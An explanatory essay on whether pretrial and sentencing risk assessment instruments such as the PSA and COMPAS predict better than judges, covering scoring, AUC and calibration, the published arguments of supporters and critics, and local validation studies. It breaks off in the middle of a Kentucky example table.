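# Do Criminal Risk Assessment Instruments Predict Better Than Judges?

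## The decisions, the instruments and how a prediction is scored

A criminal risk assessment instrument is a scored checklist used to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. An official fills it in from the person's age, charges and record. A judge sees the result before deciding on pretrial release or a sentence, and may disregard it. Courts, correctional authorities and parole boards in the United States now routinely consult these instruments, mainly because they are believed to predict better than unaided people, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. Researchers have questioned that belief. To test it, one has to define what the judge is deciding and what counts as a good prediction.

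### What a judge decides

Shortly after an arrest, a judge, magistrate or court commissioner decides what happens to the defendant until the case ends. In federal cases, the U.S. Code (2024) requires a judicial officer to order release or detention when a charged person appears before them. The choices generally range from release on a promise to return ("own recognizance"), to conditions such as regular check-ins or electronic monitoring, to money bail or jail.

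The defendant has not been convicted of the charge, so punishment is not a proper reason to hold them. The decision depends mostly on predicting whether they will come back to court and stay out of trouble in the meantime. Researchers use "pretrial misconduct" to mean either a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. States differ on whether a judge may consider the risk of new crime as well as the risk of a missed hearing.

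Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, face a simple version of the choice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes first hearings there at which the judge picks between a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which the defendant must pay to get out. Even this choice does not fully determine who stays in jail. Some people pay their cash bail and go home, while others with a signature bond remain in jail because immigration officials or another criminal justice authority has asked for a hold.

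Sentencing is different because it depends only partly on prediction. The U.S. Code requires federal judges to impose a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to provide just punishment, deter crime, protect the public from further crimes by the defendant, and provide needed training or treatment. Protecting the public depends directly on what the defendant will do next. But a judge may think a defendant harmless and still impose a long sentence as just punishment for a grave crime.

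Nobody records judges' predictions, so researchers have to infer them from decisions. If a judge was pursuing some aim other than preventing misconduct, a decision that looks like a bad forecast may not have been a forecast at all. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in courts, discusses this difficulty as the omitted payoff problem. The problem is smaller at bail hearings, where the law leaves fewer other aims to pursue, so bail decisions test a judge's forecasting more cleanly than sentences do.

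### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial instrument that courts receive for free, and its factors and weights are public. Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp built it for the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, and finished it in 2013. By 2019, Kentucky, Arizona, New Jersey and Utah used it statewide, and counties that include Chicago, Houston and Phoenix also used it, according to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019).

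The developers started with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, dating from 2001 to 2011, and kept about 750,000. They tested hundreds of possible predictors, including employment, housing, drug use and mental health. Information that required an interview with the defendant did not improve the predictions, so they left it out. The nine factors they chose cover the defendant's age, current case and criminal record, and do not include race or gender.

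The developers set the weights using logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. It gives each factor an odds ratio, the multiple by which the odds of the outcome change when the factor is present. The developers then rounded these ratios to whole points. The table lists the points given in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the initiative that helps courts adopt the PSA. The table has eleven rows for nine factors because two rows combine or adapt other factors.

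| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
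| Prior violent conviction | – | 1, or 2 for three or more | 1, or 2 for three or more |
| Failure to appear in the past two years | 2, or 4 for two or more | 1, or 2 for two or more | – |
| Failure to appear longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

Two of the totals convert to scores from 1 to 6, with 6 the riskiest. The third converts to a yes-or-no violence flag, which is "yes" at four points or more.

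Example – scoring a defendant on the PSA

Police arrest a 21-year-old for stealing a car. The defendant has another case open, has one earlier misdemeanour conviction, and missed a court date last year, but has never served a jail or prison sentence.

For failure to appear, the open case adds 1 point, the conviction 1 and the missed date 2. The total of 4 converts to a score of 4. For new arrest, age adds 2, the open case 3, the conviction 1 and the missed date 1. The total of 7 converts to a score of 5. For violence, the open case and the conviction add 1 each, and the total of 2 is too low for a flag.

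The arithmetic is simple enough to do on paper, but to avoid human error, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand. It also requires courts to report the three results separately and not combine them into a single number.

A score is a position on a scale and has no probability attached until somebody checks how often people with that score went on to fail. The Stanford fact sheet gives the rates for the scales as the developers first built them:

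| Score | Failed to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 20% | 23% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 31% | 30% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 35% | 48% | 6.1% |
| 6 | 40% | 55% | 11.1% |

By these figures, the car-theft defendant had roughly a 31% chance of missing court and a 48% chance of a new arrest. Failure rates rise with every step on all three scales, but the rate of new violent arrests stays low. The violence flag covers scores of 4 and above, and even at a score of 6, nearly nine in ten people had no new violent arrest.

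### From scores to a recommendation

The recommendation to release or detain someone comes from a separate document, which early adopters called a Decision Making Framework, and not from the PSA itself. As Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, the PSA's scoring is the same everywhere, while each jurisdiction writes its own framework to reflect its laws, resources and tolerance for risk. The framework's recommendation does not bind the judge, and a decision that departs from it is called an override.

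New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) has twelve steps. Staff first calculate the PSA and then check the charges. Murder, terrorism and certain firearms offences lead to "No Release Recommended", whatever the scores. A score of 6 on either scale leads to the same preliminary recommendation, and so does a violence flag combined with a violent current charge. For all other defendants, staff look up the two scores on a grid. The grid places the car-theft defendant, who has a 4 and a 5, on the third monitoring level, which involves a phone call every other week and a meeting every other week.

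Some charges then raise the result. If the same defendant also had a handgun without a permit, the framework would move them up a level, to home detention or electronic monitoring, even though neither six-point score would change. In the last step, a recommendation against release drops to the third monitoring level if the law does not allow detention for the charge.

Other places turn the same scores into different advice. Dane County's framework recommended either a signature bond or cash bail in one of three ranges, the highest above $2,500. The City of New Orleans framework sorts defendants into five risk levels, and a violence flag raises a defendant's level by one.

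The PSA's backers now discourage much of this. In 2018, Arnold Ventures replaced the framework with a Release Conditions Matrix, which a judge consults only after deciding to release someone. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges courts to drop detention recommendations, money bail and automatic "bump-ups" for serious charges. It says bump-ups can undermine the research behind the scores. New Jersey's November 2024 framework still includes detention recommendations and bump-ups.

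Courts add the charge back in because a defendant facing a very serious charge can still score low. A 30-year-old with no record who is charged with murder gets 2 points for violence and none for anything else, and so scores a 1 and a 1 with no flag. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* acknowledges the problem and notes that many jurisdictions add policy guidance for such cases. The initiative accepts extra guidance that leaves the judge to look at the individual case, but it objects to an automatic increase.

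A study comparing the PSA with judges may test the scores or the recommendation that a local committee built on them. Ben-Michael and colleagues, for example, evaluate the combined recommendation. If that recommendation does badly, the cause could be the scores, the framework, or a cautious choice about how much risk to accept.

### Other instruments in use

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product of Equivant, formerly Northpointe. US courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants, according to *Psychological AI*, an article on designing algorithms around human psychology. The same article reports that COMPAS uses more than 130 variables, which the company does not disclose. Outsiders therefore cannot be certain how it reaches a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct it suggest something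 close to a weighted sum.

The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R) dates from the 1990s and is among the world's most widely used instruments for sentencing and probation. It grew out of clinical psychology and criminology, and its makers offered it as a systematic alternative to a clinician's personal judgement. They used theory and earlier research, rather than a learning algorithm, to decide how to combine the answers.

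The PSA, COMPAS and LSI-R differ in length and openness, but they appear to be the same kind of device. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most instruments now in use are still simple weighted checklists, despite the frequent talk of artificial intelligence in this field. They found only one working exception, a system at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole that uses a random forest, a method that combines the output of many decision trees.

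Researchers have built stronger machine-learning models from court records to compare their predictions with judges' decisions, but no court uses these models. Their results show what prediction from recorded data might achieve, but are little evidence of how well a nine-factor checklist performs. The models may be more accurate than the checklist by a smaller margin than one would expect, because machine learning helps most when data are rich and have complicated patterns, and a typical court file contains a short list of facts such as age, criminal record and pending charges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence mixed on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods.

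### How to score a prediction

Suppose a court releases 1,000 people and police arrest 200 of them again before their cases end. The base rate, meaning the share of the whole group with the outcome, is 20%. Before the release, an instrument labelled 200 of the 1,000 as high risk. Police arrest 70 of those 200 again, and 130 of the other 800.

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
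| High risk | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Low risk | 130 | 670 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The 130 people with a high-risk label and no new arrest are false positives. If a judge had jailed everyone with the label, these people would have lost their liberty for nothing. The 130 with a low-risk label and a new arrest are false negatives. (The two figures match only because the instrument flagged exactly as many people as police went on to arrest.)

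Among people with a high-risk label, 35% have a new arrest, compared with 16% of people without it. The label therefore carries information, because people who have it are about twice as likely to have a new arrest, even though most of them do not.

The share of correct labels is a poor guide here. The instrument labels 740 people correctly, or 74%, but labelling everyone "low risk" would be correct for about 800, or 80%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly warn that where fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is more than 95% accurate.

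Researchers therefore usually report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest was given a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The example has 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs. The person with the new arrest has the higher label in 70 × 670 = 46,900 of them. The two people share a label in another 96,200, which count as half, or 48,100. Dividing the total of 95,000 by 160,000 gives an AUC of about 0.59. This is a little below the range of 0.64 to 0.73 that one systematic review found for six pretrial instruments.

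The AUC has the advantage of not depending on where anyone draws the line between low and high risk, but a court has to draw that line somewhere. A lower line flags more of the people who will cause trouble but also more who will not, and a higher line flags fewer of both. Statistics cannot settle how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime, so two judges who agree entirely about a defendant's risk can still disagree about bail.

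The AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match what happens. Among people given a 20% risk, for example, about 20% should turn out to have the outcome. If the instrument's developers attach a risk of 35% to the high label and 16% to the low one, it is calibrated, because people with those labels were arrested again at those rates. If they instead attach 70% and 32%, the ranking doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.59. But the probabilities now imply 396 new arrests among the 1,000 people, when there were 200. A judge who took the 70% at face value might well jail someone whose real risk was 35%.

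Conversely, an instrument that gave all 1,000 people a risk of 20% would be calibrated for the group as a whole, but it would have an AUC of 0.5 and be no help in choosing between them.

Calibration is especially likely to fail when an instrument is used in a new place, because base rates differ. *PSA Research*, a summary of local studies by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, reports outcomes for people released before trial in two counties in 2017 and 2018. In Fulton County, Georgia, 16% failed to appear, 24% had a new arrest and 7% had a new violent arrest. In Pierce County, Washington, the figures were 32.5%, 29.3% and 8.3%. The same PSA score could easily correspond to different risks in the two counties, and the initiative warns new users in its guide that they will not know their local rates until they have collected data.

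All of these measures rely on outcomes that can be observed only for people who were released, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Fulton County held 13,965 people for the entire period before trial, and nobody knows how many of them would have missed court or been arrested again if released. Researchers can't just assume that these people would have behaved like released people with the same scores, because the judge may have jailed them for reasons the record does not show. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) gives an example from lending. If a loan officer approved a loan that an algorithm would refuse, the repayment record shows which of them was right, but there is no such record if the officer refused a loan that the algorithm would approve. Similarly, it is fairly easy to check an instrument that is stricter than the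 judge and hard to check one that is more lenient, although researchers have found partial ways to do so. The problem also affects the data used to develop the instruments, since the 750,000 cases behind the PSA all came from defendants released at some point before trial.

### Three separate questions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi model the instrument's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded facts, such as age and criminal history, and f is the rule for combining them. They model the judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε). The term U is private information, the facts that bear on risk and that the judge can see but the instrument does not record. The term ε is noise, which is anything that sways the judge's prediction without improving it, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's tiredness. Private information can make the judge more accurate than the instrument, but noise can make the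 judge less accurate, and we cannot tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

Their framework separates three questions that people tend to conflate in public argument. The first is whether the instrument predicts outcomes, which researchers can test by comparing scores with outcomes among released people, without considering judges. The second is whether it predicts better than a judge. An AUC of 0.65 cannot settle this because it measures only the instrument's performance, and the selective labels problem makes the judge's performance hard to measure. The third is whether judges decide better with the instrument, since a judge may ignore a good score or override it in just the cases where it was right. To find out, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without the instrument in cases that are otherwise alike.

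## Three answers to the question and the arguments for each

Lawyers, statisticians and reform groups have argued about these instruments for more than a decade, and most of them give one of three answers. Some hold that instruments already predict better than unaided judges. Others hold that nobody can predict well enough, with or without an instrument, to justify taking away a person's liberty. A third group says that the score's accuracy is the wrong thing to test, because a judge still makes the decision and may ignore or misread the score.

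These answers conflict less than they seem to. A person could consistently believe that the PSA predicts better than the average judge, that its predictions are still too poor to justify jailing anyone, and that many judges would not follow it.

### Instruments already beat unaided judges

*The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) replies to *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) by the Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform organisation that had once promoted the instruments but now wanted courts to abandon them. The reply grew out of an open letter that 19 other scholars endorsed, including Christopher Lowenkamp, who helped build the PSA.

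Their argument starts with how courts decide without an instrument. American jails take in more than 10 million people a year after arrest, and a judge usually has a few minutes to review each person's record and charges. The law still requires a prediction, so abolishing the instrument would leave the judge to make it alone. Desmarais and colleagues write that the benchmark is "not perfection but rather improving upon unaided human judgment".

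Judges may not predict well on their own. They are rushed, and they get little chance to learn from their mistakes because they never see what the people they jail would have done if released.

Judges can also read the same fact in opposite ways. In *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2023), the law professor Christopher Slobogin writes that a defence lawyer may describe a client's hard circumstances to win leniency, but the judge may take them as a sign of danger. The PSA gives the same points for the same record, whoever the judge is. Desmarais and colleagues add that decades of research in many fields have found statistical predictions more accurate than human ones.

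Supporters of the instruments accept that biased policing and charging affect criminal records, and that any assessment using those records will carry some of that bias. But an unaided judge reads the same records, and nobody can see how much weight the judge gives to each item. Citing a 2021 chapter by Goel, Shroff, Skeem and Slobogin, supporters argue that an instrument's weights can be inspected and that its faults are easier to fix than a person's. A developer who finds that one factor exaggerates the risk for Black defendants can lower its weight, but there is no equally direct way to change how a judge weighs that factor.

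Desmarais and colleagues want the score to inform the judge's decision, not replace it. Slobogin goes further and would make a well-validated result "presumptively dispositive", meaning the judge must normally follow it. Barring unusual circumstances, a court could detain someone before trial only if the instrument put them at high risk of flight or crime. A judge could depart from the result only on extremely persuasive evidence. His examples are a defendant who has threatened to kill his wife if released, and one who missed court twice but has since got a job and a car.

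Slobogin attaches conditions to this. Developers should train the instrument on local data, and its ranking and calibration should both be confirmed through periodic re-evaluation. The PSA does not strictly meet the first condition, since its weights are the same everywhere.

He expects the rule to shrink jail populations. He relies on a study of Cook County, Illinois, in which the PSA rated 7% of people as high risk for failure to appear and 8% as high risk for violent crime. If courts could hold only high-risk people, most people now in jail awaiting trial would be released.

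The number of people detained under the rule depends on the score at which "high risk" begins. Slobogin sets the threshold at 5 and defends it by comparing detention with arrest. To arrest someone, police need probable cause, which judges in one survey equated on average with 45% certainty. He thinks prolonged detention should require a risk approaching that level.

Only some of the PSA's scores meet this standard. By the developers' figures, a 5 for new arrest meets it, at 48%, so a court could detain the car-theft defendant from the earlier example. But a 5 for failure to appear (35%) and the highest violence score (11%) fall short. A court that accepted the comparison with probable cause could not detain anyone on the violence results alone.

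Slobogin (2021) proposes basing the range of possible sentences on what the offender deserves. Expert parole boards would then use instruments to decide the length and type of sentence within that range.

### Prediction is too weak to justify taking away liberty

When the Pretrial Justice Institute turned against risk assessment instruments in 2020, it gave racial equity as its first reason. It also said that the instruments could not do what their makers claimed, and that they put a "veneer of scientific objectivity" on "very weak guesses about the future".

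To support this, the Pretrial Justice Institute cites the PSA's failure-to-appear scale, which has an AUC of 0.644, where guessing would give 0.5. Researchers in many disciplines regard anything below 0.7 as poor. Some researchers accept 0.64 to 0.7 for pretrial work, but the institute sees no reason to accept a lower standard when someone's freedom depends on the result.

It also objects to what the scale measures. Courts originally used bail to stop people from fleeing, but the PSA counts every missed court date, including those of people who had no childcare or no way to get there. According to figures the institute cites, only 3% of people released on felony charges fail to appear and are still missing a year later. The AUC of 0.644 therefore measures how well the scale predicts missed court dates, most of which are not flight. We cannot infer from it how well the scale would identify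 the few people who flee.

A group of academics had published a similar critique a year earlier, in a statement sent to an Illinois Supreme Court commission. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre whose directors included two of the signers, 27 researchers signed it. The statement, *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (Barabas, Benjamin and colleagues, 2019), focuses on violence. In the data behind the PSA, 92% of people with a violence flag were not arrested for a violent crime while awaiting trial, compared with 98% of people without a flag. The signers argue that a tool built to be as accurate as possible would predict that nobody will be violent. Three of them made the same argument in a newspaper article, *The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools* (Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle, 2019), which called such predictions "more magical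 thinking than helpful forecasting".

This goes too far. The share of correct labels is a poor measure for a rare event, and by the same figures people with a flag were about four times as likely as others to be arrested for violence (8% against 2%). But a judge who jailed 100 people because of the flag would prevent about eight of them from being arrested for violence, and would jail about 92 who would have had no such arrest.

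Barabas and colleagues also argue that an estimate for a single person is too uncertain to use. A model might only be able to narrow someone's risk of violence to between 20% and 60%. If nearly everyone's range overlaps with everyone else's, they say, the model cannot distinguish dangerous people from harmless ones.

Defenders of statistical prediction have an old answer to the objection that group statistics don't apply to individuals. The psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl illustrated it with a choice between two revolvers for a single round of Russian roulette. One has bullets in five of its six chambers, and the other has a bullet in only one. You would choose the gun with one bullet, even though the odds describe what happens over many rounds and you will play only once.

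In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, Sonja Starr (2014) says that she too would choose the revolver with fewer bullets. But the number of bullets is all there is to know about a revolver, whereas recidivism models leave most of the variation between people unexplained, so someone who knows more about the defendant might predict better. Starr also points out that beating chance isn't enough to show that an instrument is useful, because it is meant to replace a judge's prediction.

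Starr was writing about sentencing, where many instruments used gender, employment and education as well as criminal history. (The PSA does not use gender, employment or education.) She found no persuasive evidence that such instruments predicted better than judges. Their supporters relied on research comparing people's predictions with those of formulas, but only five of the 136 studies in one widely cited review concerned criminal recidivism, and Starr thought none of the five meaningfully supported the instruments then in use.

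She also describes a study in which federal probation officers watched a video about a person and rated the risk. They then received training in an instrument, saw its score for the same person, and rated the risk again. The researchers concluded that the officers had become more accurate, but their only evidence was that the new ratings were closer to the instrument's, so the study could hardly have produced a result unfavorable to the instrument.

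In another study that supporters cited, clinicians who knew the patients well first assessed traits such as impulsivity and lack of remorse, and a formula then combined their assessments. A sentencing checklist contains far less information, while the judge has heard the whole case. Starr therefore thinks the fair comparison is between a formula that uses a few facts and a judge who considers many. She accepts that the formula might predict better, but says existing research could not show this.

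She has a further objection to using risk scores in sentencing, which would apply even if the forecasts were perfect. A judge choosing between three years and five needs to know how much crime the extra two years would prevent, and a risk score doesn't show this. One study she cites found that longer terms reduced later offending much more among older people than among younger people, for whom time served slightly increased it. But being young raises a person's score. An accurate instrument might therefore lead judges to give long sentences to people whom prison makes more likely to offend after release, although those people could commit fewer crimes in the community while imprisoned.

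The Pretrial Justice Institute and Barabas and colleagues also consider the data too distorted to use. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and some arrests are wrongful. Studies have found that police arrest Black Americans more often than white Americans for drug offences, although the two groups use drugs at similar rates. A model trained on arrests therefore partly reflects where police have looked for crime.

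The institute gives the example of San Francisco, where cases took an average of 90 days for Black defendants and 77.5 days for white defendants. A Black defendant was therefore more likely to still have an open case when arrested again, and an open case adds three points to the PSA's new-arrest total.

### The test is what judges do with the score

A risk score affects a defendant only when it changes a decision, so its accuracy matters only in those cases. The change can do harm as well as good. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, write that the effects of risk assessment "depend crucially on how judges use them".

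Example – a more accurate instrument that leads to worse decisions

Suppose a judge and an instrument make opposite predictions about whether each of 100 defendants will get into trouble. The instrument is right about 60 of them and the judge about the other 40, so the judge would get 20 more cases right by always following the instrument.

This judge follows the instrument in half of the cases and overrides it in the other half. The instrument is right in 40 of the 50 cases where the judge overrides it and wrong in 10. The judge is therefore right 20 times by following it and 10 times by overriding it, for a total of 30, which is fewer than the 40 the judge would have got right with no instrument.

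A more discerning judge overrides the instrument in only 5 of the 60 cases where it is right, and in 30 of the 40 where it is wrong. With the instrument's help, this judge gets 55 + 30 = 85 cases right, more than either the judge or the instrument alone.

The instrument is equally accurate in both versions, so a study comparing its predictions with an unaided judge's would give the same result for both and would not show the difference that matters to defendants.

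In her 2018 study of Kentucky, Stevenson conjectured that judges had used their discretion "to override the risk assessment when it was correct" rather than to correct its errors, Slobogin reports. When the state made risk assessment mandatory, more people went home without having to post bail, but more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). Stevenson told The Intercept that judges were "going back to their prior ways".

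Judges may also differ so much in how they use a score that it has no single effect. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* (2020) found that the use of risk assessment at sentencing varied widely in Virginia, though others had praised the state's instrument as a national model. Its survey found judges quite divided about the practice. Monahan later co-wrote the 2021 defence of pretrial instruments, so someone can support the instruments without being confident that judges will use them as intended.

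People can also take a score too seriously. Barabas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's guesses at the reoffending rate of offenders with a higher-risk label were more than twice the true rate. Starr quotes interviews with Canadian lawyers and probation officers, many of whom struggled to understand what the probabilities meant. They tended to regard someone with a high score as dangerous, when the score meant only that the person shared characteristics with a group that reoffended often.

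A score can also change which considerations a judge puts first. Starr tested this in a small experiment with two fictional defendants who had committed slightly different versions of the same crime. All participants read the same facts, and half also saw risk scores. Those without scores gave the longer sentence to the defendant who seemed more blameworthy, while those with scores gave it to the one rated riskier. She treats the result as tentative, since judges in real cases might behave differently. But if judges do respond this way, a score could lengthen sentences without improving predictions, because judges would give risk more weight relative to blameworthiness.

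The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared real decisions made with and without a score.

### How each side answers the others

Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin (2019) replied to the academics' newspaper article two days later in *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*. They argue that the tools estimate relative risk, so an instrument can usefully rank people by risk even when nobody can say exactly how likely one person is to offend. They also say that several of the complaints do not apply to the PSA, whose scoring is public and which reports flight and danger separately. They add that judges without an instrument also rely on criminal history, and can see the defendant's race as well.

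The reply is less convincing on arrest data. Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin state that the PSA does not rely on arrest records. It counts past convictions rather than past arrests, but it also counts pending charges, and its developers chose the weights on two of its three scales to predict new arrests. The authors treat the use of arrests as a flaw in testing that researchers could fix by checking the scores against other indicators of crime. Such checks would be useful, but the weights would still be based on arrest data.

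A weakness of the Pretrial Justice Institute's threshold of 0.7 is that it does not compare instruments with judges. If an unaided judge hypothetically ranked people with an AUC of 0.60, removing an instrument with an AUC of 0.644 would make the ranking worse.

The institute can answer that this assumes courts must keep using predictions to decide who goes free. It wants courts to consider detention for far fewer people, give those people a proper hearing, and help everyone else get to court. A court that arranges transport or sends reminders to all released defendants does not need to predict which of them will forget. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, in *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, likewise wants courts to end secured money bail and release most accused people without using instruments.

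Desmarais and colleagues agree with the institute's broader programme but think instruments can help carry it out. The programme still requires some prediction, because a judge at a hearing on whether to detain someone as dangerous has to estimate the danger. The instrument's defenders can ask why the judge should do so without help.

If Stevenson is right that results depend on how judges respond to an instrument, its AUC alone is not enough to justify adopting or rejecting it, even when the AUC is as low as 0.644. Defenders of the instruments blame the judges. Desmarais and colleagues say that many judges are unwilling to release people whatever their score, and that where release rates did not rise, they would have risen if judges had followed the scores.

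Slobogin goes further, concluding from Kentucky that courts should require judges to follow the instrument. He credits the PSA with the early rise in releases, but Stevenson links the rise to a 2011 law, two years before the developers finished the PSA. The mistake does not affect his main point that judges who are free to disregard a score might do so.

Requiring judges to normally follow the score would largely remove the problem of misuse, but the quality of decisions would then depend almost entirely on the score's accuracy. A weak or badly calibrated instrument would do more damage, and judges could rarely act on important information that the instrument does not record.

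### Positions in 2025 and 2026

The Pretrial Justice Institute has lost much of its capacity to argue against risk assessment instruments. Shang (2025) reported in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* that it was among the organisations that lost money when the US Department of Justice cancelled more than $820 million in funding. In November 2025 the Pretrial Justice Institute (2025) announced a "generative pause", with its staff moving to advisory roles from January 2026. It described the pause as a time for renewal and reflection, and did not withdraw its opposition to the instruments.

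In *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, Stevenson and Cox (2026) connect early statistical risk assessment with the eugenics movement. Stevenson adds this historical criticism to her earlier work on judges but does not withdraw or revise that work.

Some policy groups still support instruments. The R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026) recommends that states require courts to use a validated risk assessment at the earliest bail decision. The think tank adds that the assessment should never be the sole basis for detention, a position closer to that of Desmarais and colleagues than to Slobogin's.

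### Where the answers part

Some of the disagreement is about facts that researchers can investigate. They can test how well the instruments rank people by risk, and whether a score corresponds to the same risk in one county as in another. They can also test whether unaided judges predict worse than the instruments. Starr thinks a judge's wider knowledge of the case may be an advantage, whereas Slobogin expects much of it to mislead. Researchers can also study how judges respond to scores, especially whether they tend to override the instrument when it is wrong or when it is right.

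It is harder to find out how closely arrests reflect crime. An instrument could predict arrests very accurately and still overstate the danger from people whom the police watch closely. Court records alone cannot show the size of this error because they omit crimes that went unnoticed.

Even if everyone accepted the same numbers, people would still disagree about how likely harm must be before a court may jail someone to prevent it. Slobogin cites one survey in which participants would not allow pretrial detention below a 60% chance of reoffending, and another in which 66% of people were willing to release someone with a 30% chance of a new arrest. His own standard, something approaching 45%, would allow detention in cases where the first survey's participants would not.

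They also disagree about whether an instrument only has to do better than judges do now. Desmarais and colleagues hold that an imperfect instrument is worth having if it improves on current practice. The Pretrial Justice Institute holds that a prediction must be good enough in its own right before a court may use it to restrict someone's liberty, however poorly judges predict.

The last question is whether defendants are owed a judgement about themselves as individuals. Vincent Southerland, who signed the 2019 statement, wants courts to hear defendants' stories as a check on stereotypes. Slobogin worries that judges understand middle-class people's stories better than poor people's, and wants judges to give such stories less weight.

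## How well the instruments rank people by risk

A validation study compares released defendants' scores with their later conduct, and most report the result as an AUC. Researchers have done at least a dozen validation studies of the PSA, and its performance varies considerably from place to place.

### The PSA in four places

In the most recent of these studies, *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) found an AUC of 0.63 for new arrests. For failure to appear it was 0.55, little better than guessing. They recommended that the county, which adopted the PSA in 2018, stop using the failure-to-appear score to set conditions of release. Desmarais had led the 2021 defence of pretrial instruments, so hostility to them is unlikely to explain the result.

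The county's records made this a rough test. Zottola and colleagues could use only 4,570 of 20,326 cases. The records did not show who had actually left jail, so the researchers kept only people whom the court released on a promise to return, and dropped everyone with a bail amount to pay. Staff could also enter only one outcome per case, whichever came first, so a person who missed a hearing and was arrested a month later counts as having no new arrest. This could affect many people, since staff recorded a missed court date in 37% of cases and a new arrest in another 37%. Recording only one outcome probably makes both scales look weaker than they are, because they share several factors and people who score high on one tend to score high on the other.

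In *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment*, DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues (2023) calculated scores for 4,111 people facing felony charges whom Pierce County, Washington, had released in 2017 and 2018. The county had not yet adopted the assessment, so judges had not seen these scores. The share of people arrested again rose with each point, from 19% at a score of 1 to 45% at a score of 6. The share who missed a court date followed the scores less closely. It was 23% at a score of 1 and 44% at a score of 6, but fluctuated between 31% and 37% at scores of 2 to 5. County officials told the researchers that cases at the time involved many required hearings, which gave everyone more chances to miss one.

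The largest of the four studies covers Kentucky, the first place to use the PSA. *The Public Safety Assessment* (DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2018) analysed 164,597 cases in which the defendant was released before trial between July 2013 and the end of 2014. The table also includes Fulton County, Georgia, based on the summary by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research.

| Place | Released cases | AUC, failure to appear | AUC, new arrest | AUC, new violent arrest |
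|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennington County | 4,570 | 0.55 | 0.63 | – |
| Pierce County | 4,111 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Fulton County | over 20,000 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Kentucky | 164,597 | 0.646 | 0.650 | 0.664 |

The failure-to-appear scale is the weakest in all four places, and in the randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, failure-to-appear rates also varied fairly little with the score. But in Kane County, Illinois, the PSA ranked people better on missed court dates than on new arrests. In *Pretrial Assessment Tools*, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research acknowledges that an instrument's performance can vary widely with the setting, and reports that researchers recommend testing it locally before adopting it.

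### What a court can do with an AUC of 0.65

Kentucky's scale for new arrests has an AUC of 0.65. DeMichele and colleagues report enough detail to break this down by pairs, each made up of one released person who had a new arrest and one who did not. In about 55% of pairs, the person with the new arrest had the higher score. In 20% the two had the same score, and in 25% the person without a new arrest had the higher one. Adding half of the ties to the 55% gives the AUC of 0.65.

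Example – 1,000 people released in Kentucky

| Score for new arrest | People | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 449 | 27 | 422 |
| 3 or 4 | 443 | 56 | 387 |
| 5 or 6 | 108 | 23 | 85 |
| Total | 1,000 | 106 | 894 |

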